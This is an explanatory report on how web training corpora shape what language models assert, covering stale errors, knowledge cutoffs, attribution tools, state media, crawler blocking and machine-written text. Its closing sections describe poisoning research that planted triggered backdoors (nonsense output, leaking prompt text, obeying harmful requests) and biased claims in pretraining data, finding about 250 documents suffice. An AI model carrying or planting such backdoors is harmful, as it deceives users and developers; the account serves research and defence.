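| FineWeb 1.4.0 | June 2025 | One per snapshot | 450°F up to 33 times, 350°F three or four times |

The newest FineWeb version in the table contains the correction, but the error outnumbers it by about ten to one because FineWeb's developers chose a deduplication method that improved model performance. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they first removed near-copies across all snapshots together, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. A model trained on the result did much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, a rival corpus. Deduplicating each snapshot separately closed the gap, so they adopted that method, which kept the old versions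 of pages.

A pipeline that deduplicates across snapshots would probably treat the two versions of the page as near-copies, since they differ by one number, and keep only one. Whether the correction replaces the error depends on how the pipeline chooses which version to keep. Dolma 3 keeps the latest capture, and *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes a corpus that does the same. RefinedWeb's developers instead split Common Crawl into 100 parts, each with a slice of every crawl. Once they had kept a URL from one part, they dropped it from all later parts, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). The version they kept could therefore come from almost any year.

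Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, about eight months after the correction, but its newest crawl was from December 2024, so its web text has only the false figure. Any developer who builds a new model on DCLM today will train on that figure too. The site's owner can't change that or correct the other sites that copied the sentence.

### Why a model's knowledge is older than its cutoff

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether models' knowledge really reaches that date. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on each version, that is, how badly the model predicts the text:

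perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens) )

A model predicts text better when it has trained on it, so the month with the lowest average perplexity indicates which version of Wikipedia most closely matches the model's training data. Cheng and colleagues call this month the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, a corpus from EleutherAI, best matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. The researchers searched that training data for Wikipedia articles and found that over 80% were versions from before 2023.

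"Dated Data" gives two reasons why a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. First, new crawls contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Second, deduplication misses many near-copies, some of which differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. One model, FalconRW, had learned Wikipedia articles even though its developers had excluded wikipedia.org. The Pile avoided the problem because it contained relatively little crawled text and included its copy of Wikipedia three times. When its developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date. A developer can therefore push a model towards newer text by repeating that text in the training data.

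These models are old, and the test needs access to a model's probabilities, which commercial developers rarely give. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly fell. Grok-4's answers got worse in late 2024, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, showed one drop in February 2023 and another in December 2024. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the only drop came in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. Refusals complicate these results, since developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, including events the models may know about.

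A model's estimated cutoff also depends on the kind of question used to test it. Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff of Llama 3.3 at October 2023, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models for use in financial research, found that the 70-billion-parameter version did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021. The same study found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models may also know about events from a few months after their stated cutoff, partly because developers collect some post-training data later.

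A model can also learn a correction and not use it. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found at least 20 models that knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of the 20 named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. Putting the date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, usually helped much less. Decades of text use the old provinces, which probably explains much of this.

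In medicine, by contrast, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models recalled superseded guidelines with only 25% to 54% of the accuracy they achieved on current ones. Older text therefore does not always have more influence on a model than newer text. One possible reason is that doctors and health sites repeat a new guideline widely, while few people rewrite old pages to mention a new province.

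### Matching an answer to training text

The opposite approach is to start from a model's answer and look for its source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, does this for OLMo models by searching all their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes an index of 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, the program finds where the phrase would fall in the list, as in a dictionary, and the neighbouring entries show how much of the phrase occurs in the corpus. OLMoTrace does this from every position in the answer and keeps the longest matches. It discards matches made up of common words, keeping about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how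 well they fit the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

If OLMo outputs the claim that most cakes bake at 450°F, OLMoTrace may well find the recipe site where that wording appears. A match proves that the model trained on those words, but not that this page caused the answer, since the model might have learned the figure from paraphrases elsewhere. A match is also no evidence that the figure is right. Liu and colleagues warn against inferring either causation or accuracy from a match. The absence of a match proves even less, because the tool misses any page that makes the claim in other words.

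Small changes to a text can defeat the tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival tool did. Matches may also lie in unimportant parts of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgments, 86% of the matching text was in the reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision, though a decision is presumably short and contains little text to match.

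Newer tools search by meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that retrieves the training passages that the model represents internally in the most similar way to its answer. This should catch paraphrases, but the developers call it a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

### Estimating influence

Influence estimation asks a harder question, namely how the answer would have changed if a given page had been missing from the corpus. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the page, which is far too expensive to repeat for billions of pages. Influence functions approximate the result from the trained model:

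change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(page)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and N is the number of training documents. Each ∇L shows how small changes to the parameters would change the loss on one text. If training on the page and training on the answer would move the parameters in the same direction, removing the page makes the answer less probable. H adjusts for how the parameters interact. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 32 billion parameters it has about 10²¹ entries, and nobody can compute its inverse exactly.

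In 2023, Anthropic researchers used an approximation on a model with 52 billion parameters, but searched only part of its training data. Liu and colleagues consider the method infeasible for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Even a perfect estimate for each page could mislead. If FineWeb contains the false recipe page 33 times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy gets a low score even though together they may have produced the answer. The methods also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. This would be a serious problem in a lawsuit over whose text a model relied on.

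### What a recall can reach

Two withdrawn datasets give an idea of how well anyone can recall training data after its release.

In March 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, compiled from Common Crawl. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that it suspected of leading to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list immediately. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection organisations.

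People who had used the list had already downloaded the images, and LAION could not delete their copies. It could only suggest that they compare the two lists and delete any images that were only on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on its developer Runway's Hugging Face page until August 2024, and many people had copied it by then.

Books3 contained the text of about 197,000 books from a pirate library. The programmer Shawn Presser released it in 2020, and EleutherAI made it part of the Pile. In August 2023, its host removed it after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and authors, but copies continued to circulate on file-sharing networks. Before the takedown, GPT-J and Pythia had been trained on the Pile, Meta had used Books3 for its first LLaMA model, and, according to the 2025 copyright ruling,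 Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. Removing the dataset did not change these models. EleutherAI released the Common Pile, an openly licensed successor to the Pile, in 2025.

The records for LAION and the Pile were good enough to identify what had to be removed. LAION had a link for every image, and Books3 was a separate, labelled part of the Pile. This made it possible to train future models on cleaned versions of the datasets, but it didn't change existing models.

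Removal requests to Common Crawl have even less effect. Common Crawl says that its archive format does not allow deletion, so when a publisher asks for removal, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public indexes. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by The Atlantic found no sign that any content file had changed since 2016. Common Crawl rejects the accusation that it lied to publishers. Hiding the pages also makes them harder to trace, because a publisher who searches the index will find nothing even though the articles are still in the files. Similarly, FineWeb dropped some domains in version 1.3.0 after a legal notice, but the earlier versions remain available and presumably still contain them.

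### Hashes, manifests and bills of materials

Most proposals for better records borrow from software security. A hash, such as Common Crawl's digest, shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. Hashes would help users of a list like LAION-5B, because an attacker can replace the content at a listed address. Common Crawl's digests protect better against accidental changes than against fraud, because they use SHA-1, an old method for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017.

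When studying a model's beliefs, hashes are useful mainly for establishing which version of a page the model trained on. They don't show that the text was true or honest when it was captured. The recipe page had a valid hash when it said 450°F, and a page of propaganda can have one too.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe in prose how and why a developer assembled a dataset. They are easy to write and read, but Cheng and colleagues point out that datasheets rarely track versions closely enough to show, for instance, whether a web crawl also contains old copies of Wikipedia. Readers must also take the developer's word that a datasheet is accurate.

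A data bill of materials is a more exact list that a program can check. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes that it name each dataset, describe each transformation and include hashes, but not the data itself, so a developer could document licensed or private text without publishing it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that writes and signs the list automatically, which makes it harder for a developer to leave something out. But the signature covers only what the platform processed, and someone could have filtered or rewritten the text before it arrived.

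Signing is already normal for finished models. Nvidia signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to a source cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) finds that the main software signing schemes largely do not cover where training data came from, and that any such assurance depends on how widely developers adopt it.

For the recipe site, a signed list naming FineWeb 1.4.0 would establish that a model's training data could include the false page up to 33 times. Proving that it did would also require a record of which documents the developer sampled from FineWeb. Open developers could publish this record with little effort, and they could add the URLs of the copies they discarded. Closed developers have commercial and legal reasons to refuse, and existing disclosure rules require much less detail. They could instead show the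 list to an independent auditor, who could check a particular page against it without seeing the rest of the corpus.

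## Audits of what the corpora contain: state media, withdrawn publishers and machine-written text

Even when researchers can't trace a model's answer to a particular page, they can count what a public corpus contains. Recent audits have looked for text that governments write or control, news publishers that have blocked crawlers, and pages written by language models. These counts show only what a model could have learned, but one group has also traced state media from a corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

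### Chinese state media, from corpus to chatbot

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The researchers argue that a government can influence chatbots it neither owns nor regulates, even without intending to, because it controls much of the text in its language that crawlers can reach for free.

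China is a good test case because researchers can identify some of the text its government writes. An earlier project had traced 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles to government scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought", and called the two collections state-coordinated media.

The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus built on Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough sequences of five words:

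similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²) ≥ 0.2

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in the first and second documents. Two articles with 500 different sequences each would need 100 in common, far more than two writers would produce by chance.

Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was about the same for pages that mention football or the weather, but rose to between 3% and 24% for pages that mention political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked every state outlet would still have trained on it.

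Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain by 41 to one. This exaggerates the gap a little, because it compares copies anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one. Developers also often add Wikipedia separately, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, so a crawl understates Wikipedia's weight in the training data.

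Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested their models for memorised phrases. The team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase and checked whether each model produced something close to the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The team estimated that the state phrases were no easier to guess. This is good evidence that both companies trained on state-coordinated text, but it doesn't show where they found the text or how much of it they used.

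The third study is the only one that changed what a model trained on. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave every copy the same instruction training in English, asked it 144 questions about China's leaders and political system, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state news had a weaker effect, and ordinary web pages had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country, while the one trained on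 64,000 ordinary pages called it autocratic.

The versions differed only in their extra text, so the experiment shows that scripted news can make a model favour the Chinese government. The 80% means that the new answer beat the old one in four comparisons out of five, perhaps narrowly, where no effect would have given 50%. The conditions made a large effect more likely, because the articles came at the end of training, when text tends to have more influence, and the model had little other Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely these conditions match the training of commercial models.

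The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer tokens with it. The fourth study tested whether commercial models also favour the government more in Chinese than in English, as they should if they learned from the same kind of text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language to hide which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. With an AI judge and a larger set of questions, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

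The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. Its sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese also suggests how such answers spread. Half of the requests asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and only 30% sought information or an opinion.

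In the experiments in studies four and five, changing the language changed the answers, but this is only indirect evidence about state media. Answers in Chinese may favour China because of who writes Chinese text, because censors remove criticism, or because developers handle Chinese differently in post-training.

The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The models answered about 134 questions per country in both that language and English. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. This pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China. It held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. The finding is a correlation, and countries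 without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much their people publish online.

Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive alone and argue that state control of the media explains all six better than any rival account. They seem right that the influence exists, but its size in a commercial model is unknown. The mechanism may extend beyond propaganda, since a smaller study of vaccine schedules in different countries suggested that public health authorities can influence models too.

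### The rerun on newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later built a companion website that repeats studies two, four and six on models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Messing, all of them still favour Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

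Measured memorisation of state phrases was much higher than before, but the test had changed. According to the website's *Memorization Evidence* page, the team now accepts a match anywhere in the answer, for both old and new models. Only the new models were told to continue the text without comment, and their answers could be four times as long. Larger models memorise more, so some of the increase is probably real.

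The team also dropped questions that a model refused to answer, which the original paper had kept. Some models refused often. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions in the international comparison, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness in the method. A small gap between languages can mean that a model has little slant or that it has the same slant in each language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of pairs, but *Model Audit* explains that its English answers are strongly pro-China too, which leaves little difference to measure. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared models within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

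Nobody has rerun the third study on a current model, so the causal evidence still comes from small Llama models that are several years old.

### State media in 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the count far beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for every page from a list of state media websites. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles in 114 languages, from 58 million distinct web addresses. Many articles are repeats because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

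State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media worldwide, grades outlets on seven levels of control. Li and colleagues merged these levels into two groups, independent outlets such as the BBC and controlled ones such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the two groups' English pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. Their share first jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It jumped again from 2024, when independent pages fell several-fold and controlled ones changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers.

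State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these totals by each kind's share shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones dropped from 0.22% to 0.01%. The 93% therefore mostly reflects the decline of independent state media, rather than a flood of government propaganda into English corpora.

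The labels also affect the trend, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. About 9 million pages therefore count as controlled, including many from years when they would have counted as independent. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%. The controlled group is also very mixed, including Al Jazeera and outlets in Singapore and South Africa, and the label does not indicate whether an article is accurate.

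State media makes up much more of the text in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
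| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The remaining pages come from independent or unrated outlets. Uyghur has only 166,000 pages in FineWeb-2, so its 17.8% is about 30,000 pages, which one news organisation could publish in a few years. Even in Uyghur, "controlled" outlets are not necessarily Chinese, because Radio Free Asia, a US broadcaster with a Uyghur service, belongs to the agency that changed category.

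Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language with little other text. The situation in these languages is close to that. A developer who wants a model to work in Turkmen can't easily do without the state's pages.

Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.2% of the Chinese portion of FineWeb-2, while an earlier study found 1.64% in CulturaX. The two audits probably agree better than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on state media's own websites, whereas the earlier study counted state media text wherever it appeared. The earlier study found only 12% of that text on known government or news sites, which is also about 0.2% of the Chinese portion of CulturaX. The lists of sites differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that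 counting websites may miss most of the state media text in other languages too.

English-language state media can also be very one-sided on particular subjects. Li and colleagues' case study of Russia and Ukraine included 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements on most topics about Crimea. But private newspapers have also covered Crimea at length, so the Russian outlets' share of all the text about Crimea in a model's training data must be far lower.

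### Publishers who withdraw

A site owner can use robots.txt, a public file, to ask particular crawlers not to fetch certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) examined whether reputable news sites and misinformation sites use the file differently. It took 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades mainly English-language sources by hand.

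Of the reputable sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Many misinformation sites had no such file, so among all working sites the figures were 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

Publishers had already begun to block AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 websites by Longpre and colleagues, reported a rise in these restrictions and found that sites' written policies did not always match what they enforced. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used old copies of robots.txt files to date the change among news sites. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, and by January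 2024, 50% did.

Common Crawl's CCBot is the most important crawler for open corpora. The share of reputable sites that blocked it rose from 5% in September 2023 to 33% four months later and 48% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 1% to 3%. Li and colleagues had inferred their explanation for the decline of independent state media from page counts, and these figures support it. In their data for individual crawls, the controlled share was about 70% in late 2023 and 81% in early 2024, so the change began just as more sites were blocking CCBot.

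### Whether withdrawals make models worse informed

Models seem likely to believe more false things if reputable sites leave and misinformation sites stay. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim that it happens, since they did not examine any training data. The effect may be smaller than the 60% and 9% figures suggest, for several reasons.

A new rule in robots.txt does not remove pages that a crawler has already copied. News from before 2023 remains in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots, so a developer who combines ten years of crawls still has a lot of good journalism and mainly lacks coverage of recent events. This gap could matter because few pages often cover a new event, and a small number of sources can dominate.

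Some sites also refuse to serve a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file says. The researchers requested each site's homepage under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For this crawler, then, the large gap between the two groups' robots.txt rules did not appear in actual access. When the requests used the name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites refused, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites. The researchers did not test CCBot. A refusal may not be the site owner's decision, since companies such as Cloudflare block AI crawlers on behalf of their customers.

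Licensing deals such as OpenAI's give some developers another way to get news articles, so the work of a publisher that blocks every crawler may still end up in ChatGPT's training data. Developers who release their corpora would struggle to sign such deals, because a publisher is unlikely to license articles for anyone to download. Withdrawals therefore probably affect open models more than the best-known commercial ones.

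Filtering could also help, but there is less reason to rely on it. Filters like Dolma 3's no doubt remove many crude misinformation pages along with other badly written text, but a false story written like a news report has a good chance of passing. Anyone could test this cheaply by counting how many pages from each group of sites in the robots.txt study remain in an open corpus.

The evidence indicates that independent state-funded news has nearly disappeared from recent English crawls, and that many private publishers have also asked to be left out. The effect on models' beliefs is untested. A proper test would train two models on the same corpus, add the withdrawn sites to the training data of only one, and compare their answers about events since 2023.

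### How much of the web models now write

While publishers withdraw, machine-written pages are making up a growing share of each crawl. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a model wrote or edited the text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots since January 2019, taking extra pages from the most-linked sites to have enough for comparison.

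Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes in both directions, and a raw count of flagged pages can be far off. The basic correction is simple:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the true share of machine-written pages, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector catches 70% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, and flags 17% of a crawl overall. Then p = (0.17 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 22%. Visokay and colleagues applied the same principle with two detectors and a more elaborate statistical model. They estimated the false alarm rate from crawls made before 2022, when people wrote almost everything, and the miss rate from labelled collections of human and machine text.

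The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varies widely by type of site. It is 11.6% among the most-linked sites and 27.5% among the least-linked, and about 6% for .gov and .edu addresses compared with 29.5% for .com. Among English-only pages it is 32.8%, nearly twice the figure for pages without any English.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10% of English pages in July 2026, even though Pew also sampled Common Crawl and used one of the same detectors. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as menus and login screens, which are common. It is unclear whether these choices explain the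 threefold difference. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate seems better, but both are approximate.

The share is higher still among new pages. In the July crawl, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship, although Pew Research Center warns that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that they are not a random sample. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the firm Graphite, which found that about half of new English articles were mainly machine-written, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. The machine-written share of the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles stays level, because old human-written pages gradually become a smaller part of each crawl.

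Detectors of machine-written text are much less reliable on single pages than on large samples. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that 4.36% of the English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 contained significant machine-written text. One detector flagged 156 articles and another flagged 96, but only 45 articles were on both lists. A developer who deleted every flagged page would lose many good human-written ones.

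Most open corpora contain less machine-written web text than the 2026 figures suggest, because their crawls are older. The growth rate reported by Visokay and colleagues implies a share of about 11% in January 2025. Dolma 3 ends in December 2024, and most of its crawls predate ChatGPT. However, its quality filter selects for text that resembles chatbot answers, so it could well have favoured pages that a chatbot wrote and raised the share, though nobody seems to have checked.

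### Model collapse and recycled errors

The best-known worry about machine-written text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare knowledge. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a thousand, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 pages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn the fact from those pages alone, and neither can later models trained the same way. Common facts survive this process much longer than rare ones.

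*Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Such proofs concern simplified models, and the benchmark gains from rewritten pages in *Recycling the Web* suggest that synthetic data does less harm in practice. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference: adding synthetic text carelessly may cause collapse, but choosing it carefully may prevent collapse or even improve the model.

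Keeping human-written text in the training data also prevents model collapse, but *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that this assumes developers can tell human-written text from machine-written text. For older pages they can use the date, since nearly everything in Common Crawl from before 2022 is human-written. This older text will not run out, but it contains nothing about later events.

Model collapse is about what models forget, but mistakes passed from one model to the next may matter more for what models believe. A chatbot could plausibly make a false claim that a site publishes, a crawler copies and a later model trains on. Many sites use the same few models, so they may publish the same error in different words, which deduplication would leave in place. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that models are more likely to learn consistent errors of this kind than random ones. But nobody appears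 to have traced a particular error through all these steps into a later deployed model. The amount of machine-written text doesn't show how often this happens, because a page that a model wrote or polished may be accurate.

Bixonimania, an eye condition that researchers invented in 2024, would make a good test. The name did not exist before the hoax, so anyone could count the pages in each later crawl that treat the condition as real, then ask open models trained on those crawls about it. The news coverage that exposed the hoax would complicate the result, since the models would have been trained on it too.

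## Training experiments on how much text changes what a model asserts

To measure how many state media or machine-written pages it takes to change a model's answers, researchers plant documents in a corpus, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on a clean copy. Counting such pages in a corpus doesn't show their effect. Researchers call it poisoning when the planted text changes the model's behaviour against its developer's wishes.

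The experiments disagree about whether the effect depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. Most researchers express the share in tokens and call it the poison rate:

poison rate = (planted documents × average length in tokens) / total tokens in the corpus

Suppose text must make up 0.1% of the training tokens to have an effect. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion tokens, so someone would have to get nearly 12 million documents of 500 tokens each past the filters, and twice as many if the Allen Institute doubled the size of the mix. A state that controls its newspapers might manage that, but a lone author could not. If a fixed number of documents is enough, say a few hundred, a bigger corpus gives no protection and far more people can influence what a model learns.

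### What survives post-training

Pretraining is expensive, so early poisoning experiments on large models mostly added the planted text after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in the pretraining corpus and then turn the models into chatbots to see which effects remained. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

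They tried to plant four behaviours. Three were backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger: producing nonsense, repeating private text from the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was giving biased answers to 100 comparisons, which had no trigger and so could affect any user. Half the comparisons were about products (for example, that HP printers are better than Epson's) and half were about facts (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest).

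The nonsense survived post-training best, appearing in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger. The repetition of private text and the biased comparisons also survived. On questions that had not appeared in training, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive, although the trigger still made many answers incoherent.

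The comparisons come closest to beliefs, but Zhang and colleagues tested them in a fairly weak way. They checked which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, but not whether it used the claim in other tasks or kept asserting it when challenged. They also filled about 100 million tokens using only 4,000 training questions, 40 per comparison, so the models must have seen each exchange many times. In a real pipeline, deduplication might have removed most of the copies.

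The researchers tried lower rates only for the nonsense backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. The results therefore can't show whether the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models also had larger corpora. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce nonsense after a trigger. Repeat runs and extra versions of the two smallest models brought the total to 72 models.

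The researchers tested each model by comparing the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, because the text is then visibly broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this more than 20-fold drop in share had almost no effect on the outcome.

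Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. But the extra versions of the two smallest models trained on half or double the usual amount of text, a fourfold range at a fixed model size, and the backdoor worked about equally well throughout.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many planted documents the model had seen. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

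The two studies also roughly agree on the amount of text needed. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 that succeeded totaled 420,000 tokens and the 100 that failed totaled 168,000. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the nonsense backdoor clearly worked with a million tokens but not with 100,000.

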